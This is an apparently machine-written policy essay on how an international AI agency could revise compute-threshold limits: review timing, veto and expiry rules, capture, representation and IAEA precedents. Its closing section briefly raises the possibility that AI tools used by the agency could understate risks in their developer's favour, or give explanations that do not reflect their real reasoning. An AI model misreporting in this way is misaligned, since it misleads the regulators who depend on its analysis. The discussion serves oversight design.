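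**Scheduled reviews** would solve the problem of who goes first, and states could accept them easily because a review doesn't have to change anything. The right interval depends on how much drift the parties can tolerate. If efficiency improves by a factor of *a* each year and the parties accept drift by a factor of at most *d*, the total update lag must stay below ln *d* / ln *a* years. If efficiency triples each year and the parties tolerate a twofold drift, the limit is about seven and a half months. If a change takes four months to take effect, the experts and the council have only three and a half months for everything else. At the high-end estimate of a sixtyfold gain each year, the limit is two months, so the four-month wait alone would be too long.

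Reviews can also drag on. The Basel Convention's *Activities 2026-2027* shows that an expert group on the hazardous-waste treaty had drafted recommendations on two annexes by December 2023 and was still revising them in late 2025. A review should therefore have a fixed date for the vote that ends it.

**An automatic formula** would make most of those votes unnecessary. The treaty could divide the limit each year by the measured gain in training efficiency. A limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would fall to 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> after a year if the gain was threefold, but to 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> if it was sixtyfold. Researchers have published estimates close to both figures, so governments would argue about the measurement instead of the limit. Companies would also have a reason to hide new methods, since publishing one would lower the limit for everyone. Capping the yearly change, for example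 at a factor of four, would reduce both problems, and the council could still vote for a larger cut.

**In-house experts** help an agency notice problems sooner. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other on-site checks in 2025, ran nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. Its analysts also compare countries' reports, so they can use one country's record of an export to find an import that another country left out. An AI agency could compare records of chip sales in the same way.

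Experts can also improve their methods without a vote. Between 2019 and 2024 the IAEA's staff rewrote their procedure for planning inspections in certain states, and by mid-2025 they had applied it to 45 of them. The states didn't have to ratify the change because their obligations stayed the same. But expertise is of limited use without access, as the inspectors in Iraq discovered. AI inspectors would have the same problem if they could examine a declared training run but not the servers in the next building. Governments will find this access harder to accept than the other features because it exposes trade secrets and possibly military secrets.

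### Who wins when two states disagree?

In a dispute, a procedure's default outcome matters more than its speed. Suppose an agency's council has two members, A and B, and the treaty bans training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A laboratory publishes a method that makes training ten times as efficient, so the agency's director proposes a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. A supports the lower limit, but B opposes it because one of its companies plans to start a run of 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 30 days.

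If the cut needs approval from both members, B refuses and the company starts on time.

The treaty might instead let the cut stand after 30 days unless a member vetoes it. B can still stop the cut, but has to object openly and in time. If B only slightly dislikes the cut, it might not object. International bodies also use this kind of rule for routine business. GCERF's *Appointment of the FAC Independent Member* (2026) records that the fund's board filled a seat on its finance committee through a "Decision by No Objection".

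Under an expiry rule, the cut applies at once and lapses after 90 days unless both members confirm it. B's company has to wait an extra 60 days. A gets protection for the 90 days and a chance to bargain, but B can restore the old limit by not confirming the cut.

The strongest rule keeps the cut in force until a majority repeals it. In a council of two, a majority means both members, so A can keep the new limit for as long as it likes.

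| Rule for the cut | B's planned run | Limit after a year | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs approval | Starts on day 30 | 10<sup>25</sup> | B |
| Stands unless vetoed | Starts on day 30 if B objects | 10<sup>25</sup> if B objects | B, but only if it acts |
| Lapses after 90 days | Starts on day 90 | 10<sup>25</sup> | A briefly, then B |
| Lasts until a majority repeals it | Never starts | 10<sup>24</sup> | A |

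The same thing can happen in a larger council. Suppose six of 15 members favour a cut, five oppose it and four abstain, and any decision needs eight votes. The supporters can't pass the cut, but if it is already in force, the opponents can't repeal it.

The repeal rule also gives the director a lot of power. In the council of two, the director could cut the limit to 10<sup>23</sup>, which is stricter than even A wanted. The cut would last as long as A preferred it to the old limit.

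B would consider all this before joining. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B values the treaty's protection at 100 units over five years and expects four cuts that it doesn't want. If B would lose 30 units from each cut under the repeal rule, it would lose 120 in total and stay out. Under the expiry rule, each cut soon lapses, so B might lose only 5 units from each, or 20 in total, and would join. If B has most of the frontier developers, the rule that favours A most inside the council could therefore leave A with no limit on those developers.

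### Should tightening be easier than loosening?

There is a good argument for making it easier to tighten a limit. If a limit is too loose, a company may train a dangerous model that others then steal or copy, and no later vote can undo that. If it is too tight, a useful model arrives late. Let *p* be the chance that a new method makes currently legal training runs dangerous, *H* the harm if it does, and *C* the harm from an unnecessary delay. Tightening is worthwhile if *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*). If *H* is 99 times *C*, any chance above 1 per cent is enough.

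But if any one state can lower the limit and all must agree to raise it, the limit will end up as low as the strictest state wants. That state might be more worried about a foreign competitor than about safety. A low limit can also reduce safety, for example by delaying a model that would find weaknesses in software before attackers do.

The Iran nuclear deal had a ratchet of this kind. In 2015 the UN Security Council lifted its earlier sanctions on Iran, but agreed they would return 30 days after a participant in the deal reported a serious breach unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure, known as "snapback", in August 2025. In November the *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the IAEA's Board treated the old resolutions as back in effect. Because the default was for sanctions to return, Russia and China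 couldn't block them with a veto, but they deny that the resolutions are back in effect.

A better arrangement would make tightening faster but not more permanent. The agency could lower a limit at once for a few months, during which companies could apply for exemptions. Keeping the lower limit after that would take the same council majority as raising it later. A cautious state would get time to make its case, and other states would know that the lower limit would expire unless the council voted to keep it.

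### Capture, mistakes and representation

A faster agency is also a more attractive target for lobbying. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, point out that a central body gives lobbyists a single place to apply pressure, and cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. An AI agency would be especially vulnerable because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. To limit that influence, it could pay competitive salaries, restrict staff from moving straight to those companies and publish the reasons for each rule change. Dividing the work among many bodies might not help, since a large company can afford to send representatives to all of them while a small country can't.

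Leading states can capture an agency too, or other states may suspect that they have. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A country whose companies were behind could see an AI limit in much the same way, particularly if the leading companies could keep the models they had trained before the limit took effect.

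Hasty mistakes are a more direct risk of speed. A director who misread a test result could stop training runs across the world within a day. Expiry dates limit the damage from a rule that is too strict, but they don't help once a company has trained a model under a wrongly loosened limit. Loosening should therefore go through the full procedure, with time for outside experts to check the evidence. The agency also needs to remove outdated rules. Mayhew suggests that a review of the IAEA's annexes might drop nuclear-grade graphite, which has become much easier to obtain since 1997, so reports about it may no longer be of much use to inspectors.

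Most countries would have little say in a council whose members were chosen for their technical capacity. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. If votes were proportional to computing power, the United States could outvote all other countries combined. Yet limits on frontier models also affect countries that can't train them. Gomes argues that many rely on models trained elsewhere that anyone can download, so a strict limit could reduce the models available to them.

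The IAEA's Board mixes the two principles. The outgoing Board designates 13 members, largely for their advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22, with seats for each region. An AI council could require separate majorities from both kinds of member, much as the Montreal Protocol does for developed and developing countries. This would protect both groups, but it would also let either one block a change.

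### Are central agencies too slow and brittle?

Cihon and colleagues doubt that a central body would keep up, even if it was fair. Trade talks among 19 countries in 1947 took eight months to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. The round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to cut them by 38 per cent. They expect AI talks to be especially slow because a few states have far more at stake than the rest, and companies know more than governments. Once started, an agency may be brittle, because the rules that make it stable also make it difficult to reform. A weak agency may also make it harder to create a better one.

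The IAEA's history supports the first part of this argument better than the second. Getting new powers took six years, and many states still haven't accepted them. But the agency survived its failure in Iraq. Within months it was using its existing powers more fully, and it came out of the crisis stronger. Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the success of the later negotiations partly to American leadership, steady work by the agency's staff and the nuclear powers' willingness to accept some of the new measures themselves. Iraq had also just lost a war and couldn't influence the talks. An AI agency that caught an American or Chinese company breaking the rules could hardly expect that advantage.

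Separate institutions aren't always quicker. Cihon and colleagues note that the ozone treaty encouraged the use of HFCs for decades before governments resolved the conflict with their climate goals. They also accept that how brittle an institution is depends on its design, and suggest broad principles, periodic renegotiation, expiry dates and a structure that can expand in stages. Most of these would suit an AI agency, but an expiry date on the whole treaty would be risky, since one reluctant power could end every limit by refusing to renew the treaty. Expiry dates on individual rules would be safer.

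### AI tools inside the agency

An agency could work faster by using AI to read new research, estimate efficiency gains, compare chip sales with declared data centres and draft a revised annex with reasons for the changes. The IAEA is already developing AI tools for its inspections.

AI tools would help most where technical preparation causes most of the delay. If AI cut the preparation of a typical aviation standard from two years to three months, the whole change would take 11 months instead of 32. A compute threshold would drift by a factor of less than 3 in that time. AI tools would help much less with a change that governments opposed or that each state had to ratify. They might help with the problem of the IAEA's unused power, because software could produce a draft update every month without anyone deciding to start one.

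Caputo gives threshold-setting as an example of work people could partly delegate to AI. The AI system would need clear guidance about the threshold's purpose and have to give reasons, and an accountable person might still make the final decision. Caputo also suggests that people may need to keep much closer control of thresholds for critical risks, because lives depend on them. An agency could reasonably rely more on AI to decide which models to examine further than to decide which ones a company may not build.

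The best AI tools would probably come from the companies the agency regulates. A model might underestimate risks in a way that favoured its developer, whether or not anyone intended it, and staff might not notice if the analysis was too complex to check. Asking the model to explain its answer would help only if the explanation reflected how it reached that answer. The agency could use models from rival companies in different countries and investigate when they disagreed, though they might all miss the same risks. Running the models on its own computers would also keep secret data from the developers.

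Human approval can also become a formality, because an official who receives hundreds of well-written recommendations may start to sign them without reading closely. An official who checks them all may cause new delays. Governments are also unlikely to accept a burdensome limit just because an AI system recommended it, especially if a rival power built the system. The agency would need to publish enough of its data and methods for each government's experts to repeat the analysis.
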